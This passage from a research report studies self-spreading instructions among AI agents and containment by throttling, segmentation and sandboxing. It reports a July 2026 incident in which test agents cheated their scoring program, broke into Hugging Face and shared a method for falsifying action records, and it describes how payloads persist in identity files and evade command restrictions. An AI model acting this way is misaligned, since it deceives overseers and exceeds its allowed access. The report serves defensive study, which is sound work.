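The difference arose mostly on the sending side. An agent with the payload in its identity file saw it from the start of the session. An agent with the payload in an ordinary file often overlooked it or did not take it seriously, and so did not mention it to its new partner. Among agents that did pass the payload on, the success rates were closer, at about 71% and 55%.

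By the earlier formula R₀ = dq, an outbreak that spread only through identity files could grow if each infected agent met at least two new agents before someone cleaned it. An outbreak that spread through ordinary files would need about six. Preventing agents from rewriting their identity files might therefore reduce spread considerably, though attackers would then have reason to look for payloads that work well from ordinary files.

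Susceptibility again varied by model, but more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the payload in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned its partner, so not all agents lack self-correction as those in the AgentWorm tests did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so with an empty identity file. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action payloads as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

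Harmful content generally spread less well. None of the harmful ideologies spread among Claude Haiku agents. A payload for stealing secrets also failed on Haiku despite repeated searches, although it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. But Haiku agents passed on the instruction to delete files once the search found a way to present the deletion as beneficial. An agent that recognises an openly hostile idea may still accept a damaging action that looks like maintenance.

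Agents with an empty identity file and no task caught the payload most often. A coding task reduced spread, mainly because infected agents kept working on it instead of passing the payload on. A vivid personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect agents from the action payloads. Agents were more suspicious when the researchers told them they were on a social network, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the action payloads almost completely.

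The payloads also shared a style, with much talk of memory, continuity and resonance. Papadopoulos and colleagues found most of these themes about as often in new payloads that had not gone through selection, so the style came largely from the model that wrote them, and its frequency doesn't show that it helps ideas spread. Removing it did usually weaken a payload, especially a harmful one, but some payloads spread well without it.

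### The archive of Moltbook

Moltbook should be a good place to find ideas that spread between strangers, since it connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak. An archive of its posts up to 18 March 2026 is public. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 1.4 million posts and removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000. They then searched for phrases typical of self-spreading instructions, which narrowed the set to 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, to be real attempts to spread something.

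The researchers looked for copies of these posts by searching for shared links, repeated wording and similar meaning. They found several clusters that at first resembled outbreaks, but in nearly all of them, one or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent was an appeal for agents to post in a particular forum and copy the appeal into their later posts. Seven accounts, which posted at nearly the same times and were probably controlled by one person, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but their posts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, so the appeal had spread one hop at most.

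A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but it was popular with people too, and some of them may have directed their agents to it. Agents other than the promoter made fewer than ten posts containing its installation instructions.

This is the best field evidence so far, but it can't rule out spread altogether. The keyword search would miss an idea that spread without openly asking readers to repeat it. The archive contains only posts, so it also would not show an agent that stored a payload and passed it on elsewhere.

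A simulation gives some support to the negative result. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook and ran the same search for payloads, this time requiring them to spread through posts. The search failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. Even when a post did infect an agent, the agent's own posts about it were too diluted to infect others. Only a hybrid that used conventional malware for the copying had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. In that attack, the agent ran a script that overwrote its identity file.

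These results fit Zhang and colleagues' expectation that a busy channel would weaken a payload. They also suggest that an infection rate measured in private conversation should not be applied to a public forum. An attacker who wanted to influence a forum might have little use for a self-spreading text, because any post there can reach any agent and flooding the site with automated posts may be easier.

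### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed account of how the agents came to act together.

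OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

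The first message on what became the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, most of them about deceiving the program that would score their work. Some agents became coordinators and assigned tasks. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' chances of success.

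The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working login details and posted them. The break-in followed on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it. Many runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and published a statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI made the connection when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

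Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own investigation, described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

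#### Contagion or common cause

Many copies of a program can misbehave alike without any contact between them if they share an input or flaw. Several such common causes were possible here. About 95% of the agents ran the same research model, and many had the same kind of impossible task. Agents at OpenAI had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had also been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions.

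The changes in participation over time also don't show whether the behaviour spread between agents. Participation grew partly because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and it fell when large numbers of runs ended. Anyone who fitted an epidemic curve to these figures would mistake the effects of the test schedule for infection and recovery. Wu and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the large number of agents using one board whether they learned of it through a hidden channel, found it independently or were led to it by similar tasks.

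The spread of particular actions is easier to trace. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. After a second agent repeated it and posted the method, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, though some only briefly. One group of agents developed a technique for falsifying the record of their actions and shared it on the board. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain signs of its use. So many agents are very unlikely to have arrived at the same methods and target within days without communicating.

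Both explanations probably apply. Many agents were probably inclined to cheat before they found the board, because of their training and their impossible tasks. The board then spread the specific plan and the means to carry it out. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. At least one refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes that agent's judgement that another agent's activity was malicious.

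The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board, usually because they were looking for ways to cheat, so it does not estimate q for agents in general. At most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched took part in the board. No comparison group had the same tasks without the board, so it is unknown how much misconduct contact with the board added.

A board also differs from a chain of infections because a message stays where it is and can influence every later reader, even after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. Removing an infected agent therefore does not end its influence, although it would in the models of the previous section. The board preserved the plan, so no agent needed to copy a payload into its own files.

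The investigation had limits that make its details less certain. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, and about 5% of the participants had run on that same model. They found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deliberate distortion. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, but they say the text discloses any redaction important to their conclusions.

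The Hugging Face case may not be the only one of its kind. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of activity on a public wiki, DSEWiki, where agents calling themselves OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts. Some of the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board.

### From laboratory rates to deployed agents

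Zhang and colleagues' 63% and Papadopoulos and colleagues' 55% measure different events. The first is the chance that an agent adopts a payload, acts on it and sends it on, after up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each. The second is the chance that an agent with a payload in its identity file infects one new partner in a single session. Neither measures the chance of infection when an agent glances at one post among hundreds, so it would be a mistake to use either to project spread in a population whose contacts are mostly of that kind.

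Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact rates, particularly if there is a clear reason for the difference. For example, an unchanging package should outlast a message that each agent rewords, and a payload that the framework loads into the system prompt should be harder for an agent to overlook than one in an ordinary file.

Rankings of models need more care. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed most of their payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so another model may have resisted them partly because nobody had tailored a payload to it. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is firmer, because the researchers searched for payloads against that model and still failed. Rankings also go out of date quickly. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4, and by July OpenAI was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

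A harmful strategy may spread much better than the payloads in these experiments if it is useful to its recipients, so the laboratory rates are not upper limits. Most of the experimental conditions favoured infection, but the payloads did not help agents with their own tasks, so having a task tended to protect an agent. At OpenAI, the shared plan was supposed to help agents with the tasks they were stuck on, and almost every established member of the board joined in.

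Even with a reliable value for q, d would still be unknown. d is the number of agents that an infected agent reaches before it recovers or someone isolates it. Operators could measure d without releasing a payload, by recording which agents read one another's messages and files and how long that material remains available. Wijk and colleagues used the July records to trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Similar records from ordinary deployments would show whether a typical agent reaches one other agent in a day or several hundred.

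## Rate limiting

Rate limiting reduces how many others an infected machine or agent can reach before someone cleans or isolates it. It works without recognising the payload, so it is useful against messages that models reword at every hop. The best-known design is the virus throttle, from a Hewlett-Packard research laboratory in Bristol. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson based it on the observation that a worm contacts new addresses rapidly, while a machine in normal use often returns to ones it contacted recently.

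### How the virus throttle works

The throttle limits what leaves a machine, so it protects other machines and not the one it runs on. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version with four parts:

- The working set is a list of up to five recently contacted addresses.
- The delay queue holds connection requests to any other address.
- The release timer lets one destination out of the queue every second.
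- The length of the queue serves as an alarm. When 100 requests are waiting, the throttle blocks all further connections.

When a program requests a connection to an address in the working set, the throttle sends the request immediately. If the address is not in the set but the set has room, the throttle adds the address and sends the request. Otherwise the request joins the queue. Each second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same destination, and that address replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue is empty and the set is full, the throttle drops the oldest address to make room for one new address.

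Suppose an office computer has been idle for a few seconds, so its working set has four addresses and one free place. Its user opens a web page that loads content from three servers the computer has not contacted recently. The first request takes the free place and is sent immediately. The other two wait in a queue, one for up to a second and the other for up to two seconds. The user may not notice the delay.

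Suppose a worm on the same computer tries 20 new addresses per second. The throttle releases one per second, so the queue grows by 19 per second and reaches 100 after a little over five seconds. At that point the throttle blocks everything, and only five or six of the worm's requests have left the machine.

The throttle delays requests before it blocks anything, so a mistake usually holds up a healthy program for a few seconds. It can therefore act on weaker evidence than a system that disconnects a machine at the first suspicious sign.

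### Tests on Nimda and artificial worms

Twycross and Williamson infected a throttled machine with the 2001 worm Nimda and measured how long the queue took to fill. They also wrote a harmless test worm with an adjustable speed, and built a variant of the throttle for the kind of traffic Slammer used.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
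| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The fastest worms filled the queue sooner than expected from their average speeds, perhaps because they sent requests in bursts. The paper also gives Nimda's speed as about 200 attempts per second in one place, but either figure is far above the limit.

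In a second experiment, they released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and varied how many had the throttle, with ten runs at each level.

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | Full |
| 25% | Little change | Down by about a quarter |
| 50% | Little change | Down by more than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in 20 minutes, and not all 16 after 70 | About a tenth |
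| 100% | No spread | None after a short time |

A throttled machine can still catch the worm from an unthrottled one, and the network was so small that a few unthrottled machines were enough to reach all the others. The drop in traffic still had some value, because Nimda's flood of connection requests had made routers and firewalls fail.

There is less evidence on how the throttle affects users. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no loss of performance, and neither did early users in a larger trial. Twycross and Williamson also replayed recorded traffic from HP's internal network through a simulated throttle. Most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle raised no false alarms. They describe these results as preliminary, and all of them come from HP, which later sold the throttle.

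### Email, instant messaging and HP's products

In 2003 Williamson adapted the throttle to email, where a virus sends messages to different addresses much faster than a person does. He tested an implementation with real viruses and reported that it quickly slowed and stopped their messages without affecting normal ones.

Two researchers had warned that malicious software could spread so fast over instant messaging that throttling was unlikely to work. Williamson and Parry responded in 2004 with data on 710 users of a messaging server, and concluded that a throttle on the server would be effective. From the users' contact lists, they also concluded that such software would spread more slowly and less completely than the two researchers had suggested, even without a throttle. Of the early studies, this one is closest to the situation of agents, because the contacts on a list are real recipients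 and one server carries everyone's messages.

HP released the throttle for two of its server lines in February 2005 (Fisher 2005, *HPs Virus Throttle Aims to Halt Worms Spread*). It also built a coarser version into network switches. *Configuring the Per-Port Filtering Mode*, from an HP switch manual, lists four sensitivity settings, with thresholds ranging from 15 to 54 new destinations in a short period. In throttle mode, the switch blocked a suspect machine's routed traffic for up to two minutes, and repeated the block if the behaviour continued. At first the switches checked only traffic between subnetworks, so a worm could spread freely within one. Tech Monitor reported that HP later closed this gap. HP's stated aim, in a manual, was to reduce a worm's impact and give administrators more time to isolate infected machines.

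### Slow worms, contact lists and partial deployment

A worm that contacts slightly less than one new address per second never fills the queue. Throttles on every machine would still slow its spread considerably. The simulated Code Red in the earlier section sent 10 probes per second and infected 1% of vulnerable machines in 2 hours 43 minutes. At one probe per second, it would need about 27 hours, slightly longer than the day that Moore and colleagues thought specialists would need to prepare a treatment. To keep the reproduction number below 1, defenders would have to clean the average machine within about 3 hours 20 minutes, rather than 20 minutes.

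That gain depends on the worm choosing addresses at random, because nearly all its permitted probes then miss. Even with the throttle working as designed, a worm with a list of vulnerable machines could stay below the same limit and infect almost 3,600 of them an hour. Each of its contacts would be as effective as about 12,000 random ones. Worms that spread through their hosts' normal communications need no new contacts.

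Partial deployment is a further weakness, and its severity depends on where the limiters are. Wong, Wang and colleagues compared several locations in *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (2004), using mathematical models and simulations. Limiters on individual machines, or on routers at the edge of a network, slowed a worm only in proportion to their number. Limiters on backbone routers, which carry traffic for many networks, slowed it about as much as a limiter on every machine whose traffic they covered.

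A limiter also needs a good way to tell which new connections are suspicious. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several methods on recorded traffic from a large network and found substantially fewer errors with limits based on the domain name system, the Internet's directory of names and addresses. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, while a worm that generates its own addresses has no name to look up.

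*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposes capping the total number of different addresses a machine may contact over weeks or months, because a limit on speed fails against slow worms. If each probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability p, an infected machine that may contact M addresses infects Mp others on average. The outbreak is certain to die out if M is at most 1/p. For Code Red, that allows 11,930 addresses per machine, more than most users would need. With a cap of 10,000, total infections would stay below 360, about 0.1% of the vulnerable machines, with 99% probability. The cap works at any worm speed and doesn't require detecting the worm.

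### How few contacts agents could have

The same reasoning gives a far stricter limit for agents. Code Red's cap could be generous because only about one in 11,930 probes succeeded. An agent writes to recipients that exist and will probably read the message, so the chance of success per contact is q, the infection probability. With Zhang and colleagues' average of 0.63, the cap 1/q is about 1.6, so an infected agent could contact only one other agent before someone cleaned it.

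*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of agents that trade shares, makes a similar calculation for the number of agents that read each message. It takes the probability of infection from tests of how often models follow injected instructions.

| Model and test | Injection success | Readers at which an outbreak becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 |
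| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, attacks adapted to the defences | 63.3% | 2 |

Above the threshold, an outbreak is possible but not certain. Among agents running Claude Opus 4.6, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak if each message has 10 readers, and an 85% chance if each has 20. These estimates err on the high side in one respect, because some agents that follow an injected instruction will not pass it on.

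If operators clean a share γ of infected agents in each cycle, the containment condition from the earlier section, kq < γ/(1 − γ), sets the limit on k, the number of peers an infected agent contacts per cycle. With the same success rates as upper estimates of q, k must stay below these values:

| Infection probability q | 5% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned | 90% cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 84 |
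| 0.296 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 0.63 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 14 |

If the model is resistant and cleaning is quick, a rate limit can end an outbreak and still leave agents plenty of capacity to work. If the model is compliant and cleaning is only occasional, the limit would have to be so low that it would also end most cooperation.

An unmodified virus throttle would not enforce most of these limits. It allows unrestricted contact with the five addresses in the working set and one new contact every second, or 86,400 a day. A cleaned agent can catch the same payload again, so contact with familiar peers matters as well as contact with new ones.

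The condition assumes that agents meet at random, and a limit on new contacts has more effect if they don't. Suppose six agents talk mainly to one another. A payload soon infects all six and can then spread only outside the group. At q = 0.63, the condition would allow the group as a whole only one outside contact before someone cleaned it. If each agent had its own allowance of one new contact per cycle, the group could make six in the first cycle, so the six would have to share a single allowance.

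### What a limiter could count

A framework or messaging platform could limit agents at several points, and each limit would leave some route open.

| What is limited | What it slows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to new peers | Spread between groups that rarely talk | Payloads in messages to familiar peers |
| Writes to shared stores | Flooding of a board, file store or common memory | One write that many agents read |
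| Spawned sub-agents | Creation of new agents that start with text from an infected parent | Messages to agents that already exist |
| Tool calls | Any activity that needs a tool | A single harmful call |

The limit on sub-agents deserves more attention than it gets. The parent agent writes the sub-agent's instructions, so the sub-agent may treat a payload in them as part of its assigned task, and q could be higher than between unrelated agents. Nobody appears to have measured this.

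Most existing limits for agents are meant to control cost and overload. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes quotas that slow or stop an agent when it exceeds a set running time, number of calls to outside services or amount of text processed. These quotas keep systems available but reduce the quality of the output and need careful tuning. Tying each quota to an authenticated identity makes it easier to hold someone accountable but adds administrative work. The survey lists the coordination of limits across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem. This is a serious gap for containment, because activity that stays within each separate limit can still add up to an outbreak.

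A defender also cannot assume that the basic limits are in place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) concerns agents that get stuck in loops, repeating tool calls or starting sub-agents. Its threat model allows for caps on repetition that are missing, disabled or applied to only part of the loop. Working limits restrict the amount of harm better than its severity. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action.

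### Shared boards, ordinary replies and busy agents

On a shared board, one write can reach every reader, so limiting how often each agent sends barely affects k. Wu and colleagues cite counts showing that agents on the message board of July 2026 posted an average of about 60 messages and files each over five days. A limit of one message a minute would not have affected most of this traffic, and a single post of a useful method was enough for hundreds of agents to adopt it.

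*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore recommends capping how many agents one message can reach. In one trading system it examines, every agent reads every post, so even the most resistant model it compares passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. A tenfold increase in readers would cancel out a tenfold increase in the model's resistance.

A limit on readers has to cap the total over a post's lifetime. Slowing readers down only postpones infections, because the post stays up. A platform could show a new post to a few agents first and release it more widely after a check, or let posts expire. The acceptable number of readers depends on q, the probability that a reader adopts a payload and reposts it, which is probably much lower on a busy forum than in a private conversation. If q were one in a thousand, the platform could allow each post just under a thousand readers.

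A worm can also evade a throttle by spreading through ordinary replies. The agents that Zhang and colleagues infected with AgentWorm added the payload to their answers in shared channels. Such an agent does not need to search for targets, and its message rate can remain normal. A stricter throttle could also count replies to strangers, but this would restrict customer service agents, which mostly send such replies.

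Many legitimate agents also contact new parties in bursts. An agent arranging a conference may write to fifty people in a minute, and one coordinating a large programming job may start dozens of sub-agents. Network scanners and file-sharing programs caused the same problem for the virus throttle, and administrators could exempt the few machines that needed them. Exemptions are riskier for agents, because the agents with the most contacts could also infect the most others.

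Many agents can tolerate longer throttling delays than people can, because they work unattended. People notice when a web page takes two extra seconds to load, but a ten-minute delay before an agent's first message to a new contact would often do no harm. Operators could therefore set limits hundreds of times stricter than one new contact per second. The limits in the table above are practical only if agents need few enough new contacts for their work, which operators could check in message logs before imposing any delay.

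### Circuit breakers in a simulated market

A circuit breaker stops all activity when some measurement crosses a threshold. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested several in a simulated stock market with hundreds of agents, whose decisions followed answers that the researchers had collected from real models. These agents react to the same false headline or to a price that the others have moved, but they pass no payload to each other, so the experiment shows how limits affect a cascade and provides little evidence about infection.

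Stock exchanges have a rule that pauses trading when a price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The rule never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents selling on a false headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and the average fell along with the price. A slow worm escapes a throttle in much the same way, and an alarm that compared agents' traffic with its recent average could also miss a gradual outbreak.

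A faster breaker worked much better. It froze the agents' orders, without consulting the language model, when the price moved by more than three times its usual variation within a minute. With 400 agents, it reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It did raise some false alarms, up to 2.4 per quiet hour with agents based on Gemini. The action a breaker takes when it trips also matters. Under a rule that made agents sell once they had lost 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 shocks, because each round of selling triggered the next.

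The experiment also varied how often the agents acted, which is closer to throttling. In a crash that started outside the agent population, the price fell by 9.2% without any agents. With 400 agents based on DeepSeek, it fell by 35.9% when they made decisions every minute, 24.6% when they made them every two minutes and 17.3% when they made them every four. Slower agents made the fall smaller, but the false headline still caused a crash in every run with 400 agents at all three speeds.

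Dividing each agent's sale into four smaller orders had a similar effect. It prevented every crash with 200 agents, but none with 400 or more. A limit on each agent can raise the number of agents needed for a cascade without capping their combined activity.

### Buying time for other measures

The usual reply to these objections is that a throttle only has to slow an outbreak until another defence takes over. The containment condition supports this. A throttle too weak to contain an outbreak alone can still make clean-up achievable by lowering the share of infected agents that operators must clean in each cycle. With q at 0.63, that share falls from about 76% at five contacts per cycle to 61% at 2.5 and 39% at one.

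The value of the extra time depends on what defenders can do with it. During a worm outbreak, they could write a signature or install a patch, and the repaired machines were then safe. Among agents, a signature helps only against a fixed link or add-on package. If agents reword the message, a throttle has to stay in force for as long as the payload circulates, and it hinders legitimate work throughout.

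Operators can use the time gained by rate limiting only if they notice the outbreak. OpenAI took nine days to connect the July break-in with its own agents, so even a large slowdown might not have helped. The virus throttle detected fast worms within seconds because its queue grew quickly. A queue of unsent first messages could similarly reveal an infected agent when it starts writing to new recipients. A payload that spreads through replies and shared boards would not enter that queue, so operators would need another way to detect it.

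## Segmentation and isolation

Segmentation closes some routes entirely, whereas throttling leaves every route open but slows the traffic. Segmentation can therefore limit an outbreak that nobody has noticed. It works only where the boundary is actually closed, and both network administrators and agent operators have mistakenly believed that boundaries were closed.

### Dividing a computer network into cells

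Administrators usually divide a large network into subnets, which are groups of machines with neighbouring addresses. Machines in one subnet can reach each other directly, while traffic to another subnet goes through a router. A firewall at the router checks each connection against a list of rules. A default-allow policy blocks only the connections that the rules forbid, while a default-deny policy blocks every connection that the rules do not permit. Default-deny is safer against a new worm because the worm may use a service that nobody thought to forbid, but someone has to identify every connection the organisation needs.

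If a company's firewall let office computers reach only its web servers, Slammer, which attacked database software, could not spread from an office computer to the company's databases. Code Red could still spread to the web servers, which were its target, because the firewall allows web connections whether they come from a browser or a worm.

If the boundaries hold, an outbreak can't spread beyond the cell it starts in. A worm that could infect 1,000 machines in an undivided network can infect at most 50 if the administrator splits them into 20 equal cells. But most organisations need some traffic between cells, so a worm may get through.

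Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, divide an enterprise network into cells, with a device at each border to confine a worm to a small part of the network. The device looks for machines that scan, or rapidly try many addresses, and blocks them. Weaver and colleagues report that their method stops a scanning machine after fewer than ten attempts, with very few false alarms, and can run on fast, inexpensive network hardware.

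Containment devices between network cells can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection if they keep the reproduction number for cells below 1, meaning that each infected cell infects fewer than one other on average. Whether they can do this depends on the size of the cells and on whether the device blocks single machines or the whole cell. In a hypothetical company with 65,536 addresses and 1,000 vulnerable machines, a random attempt finds a vulnerable machine about 1.5% of the time, so ten attempts find 0.15 on average. If the device blocks each machine after ten attempts, a cell with seven vulnerable machines can make 70 attempts and infect slightly more than one other cell on average, so the outbreak can grow. If the device closes the whole cell after ten attempts in total, the cell infects 0.15 others on average, regardless of its size.

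| Vulnerable machines per cell | Expected infections if the device blocks single machines | Expected infections if it closes the whole cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 71 | 7 |
| 10 | Outbreak can grow | 12 |
| 50 | Outbreak can grow | 59 |

Closing a whole cell also disconnects its healthy machines, which is another reason to keep cells small. A worm with a list of vulnerable machines defeats this defence, as it does a throttle. Nearly all of its ten attempts succeed, so even cells of one machine are too large to contain it.

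Administrators also have to know about every connection between cells. In January 2003 Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, where staff believed a firewall protected them. The firewall blocked the port that Slammer used, but a contractor's line into the company's network bypassed it. The worm spread from there to the plant's network and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down.

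### Boundaries between agents that should not meet

Agents can exchange material over a network, through files and services they share, and through text that a framework or another agent places in their context. Blocking one of these routes does not block the others, so two agents on separate networks may still exchange material by editing the same document.

Operators often run many copies of an agent at once on separate tasks, for instance to test a model. These runs do not need to communicate, and the operator may assume they cannot. Wu and colleagues checked that assumption in 14 cases drawn from 15 public code repositories. They read 70 source and documentation files and ran five tests. The cases included agents for programming, web browsing, mobile phones and business software.

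The clearest failure was in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent. It can run each task in a separate Docker container, a packaged environment with its own files, but Docker attaches these containers to one shared network by default. Wu and colleagues started two containers with the agent's unmodified software, placed newly generated data in one and retrieved an exact copy from the other. When they switched off the receiving container's network, the transfer failed, but commands inside the container still worked.

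| System | What separates the runs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on a common network | Data crossed in all three transfers |
| Harbor | A separate network for each session | A direct request to the other container timed out |
| Inspect | No network, according to the generated settings | Wu and colleagues read the code only |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Fresh data for each trial | Two trials had independent data |
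| SWE-bench Pro, scoring | Different names for result files, but one workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | Separate browser sessions, but shared applications and accounts | A possible route, which scheduling rules narrow |

The last two rows concern shared files and services, where a network setting does not help. Material that an agent writes to a shared application or folder can also remain after its run ends and reach an agent that starts later. Any public website where agents can post has the same effect, as OpenAI found when its agents used a wiki as a message board.

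The audit shows that routes exist, but not how often agents use them. The container test did not involve a language model, and the researchers supplied the other container's address, which an agent would have had to find. The 14 cases also do not show how common such gaps are, or whether OpenAI's private systems had them. Wu and colleagues recommend that operators run the same kind of test on their own systems by writing a new marker in one run and checking whether a simultaneous or later run can read it.

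### What a handoff puts into the context

Agents that work together need to pass some text to one another, so designers still have to decide what that text should contain. Wu and colleagues tested a single handoff in 20 scenarios. They gave each agent a record of prohibited work in progress, ending with a harmful tool call that had not yet run, and told it to continue. Across four models, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of trials, compared with 0–5% when they had an ordinary task.

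The researchers then cut the record short for two of the models. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 40% of trials with the full record, but in only 5–20% with a quarter, half or three quarters of it. All six harmful cases were among the 22 trials in which the shortened record ended with a complete tool call. In the other 38, it broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of harm fell from 85% to zero, but it mostly stalled or ran out of time and never completed the safe alternative.

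This suggests that a framework could separate agents while still letting them cooperate. It could pass on an agent's findings but remove any action the agent was about to take, so the recipient would have to decide on the next step itself. The evidence is preliminary, because shortening a record removes other material along with the tool call. A plan written in prose might also lead the recipient to make the same call.

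Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter division within the context itself. The system prompt would sit in a protected zone, and a separate program would screen channel messages before they entered an untrusted zone. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the labels that separate the zones.

### AgentWorm with commands blocked and with a sandbox

OpenClaw has two built-in controls that limit what an agent can do to its host computer, and Zhang and colleagues tested both against AgentWorm. One either limits the agent to a short list of harmless commands or disables the command line. The other is a sandbox, which runs all the agent's tools in a temporary container. Files the agent writes there never reach the host and disappear when the session ends.

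Each setting had 180 trials on four models, covering all the earlier combinations of route and harmful action. The figures without a control come from the main experiment.

| Stage of infection | No control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload stored in the rules file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful action carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Payload passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

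Restricting commands kept infected agents from doing damage but left them able to spread the payload. OpenClaw agents edit files with a separate tool, so an agent without a command line can still write the payload into its rules file and later send it to others. An operator who looked only for damage would think the restriction had worked, and the damage could begin as soon as someone relaxed it.

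Even the result of zero harmful actions may not hold for other payloads, because all three in this test needed a command that the restriction blocked. Zhang and colleagues say that the payload that fetches orders from outside can work without the command line. A version that did so would get past the restriction.

The sandbox stopped the whole cycle because the payload never reached the real rules file. This protection does not depend on how persuasive the message is, so it should hold for new wordings and new models as long as the container is secure. But Zhang and colleagues checked for onward transmission only in a fresh channel, after the conversation that had delivered the payload. A sandboxed agent can still send messages, so it could pass on a payload that remains in its current context. The sandbox would then limit the infectious period to one session, which would help much more for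 an agent that restarts every hour than for one that runs for days.

Few people seem to use OpenClaw's sandbox. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public index and were able to parse 82. None enabled the sandbox, and three restricted commands. Most of the owners had considered security, since 51 of the files required anyone connecting to the agent to authenticate. Authentication keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but AgentWorm arrives through a channel the owner has already allowed, much as Code Red passed through a port the firewall left open.

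Zhang and colleagues conclude that no operator uses the sandbox, but their sample can't support so strong a claim. Many of the files were templates, only 14 came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. Even in a random sample, finding none among 82 would be consistent with a true rate of about 4%. The survey is still good evidence that an optional control will protect few agents, and it supports the paper's recommendation to turn the sandbox on by default.

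Inconvenience partly explains this, at least for the related system that asks owners to approve commands. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with that system. One operator had weakened the approval setting because approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

### Identity files that agents cannot write

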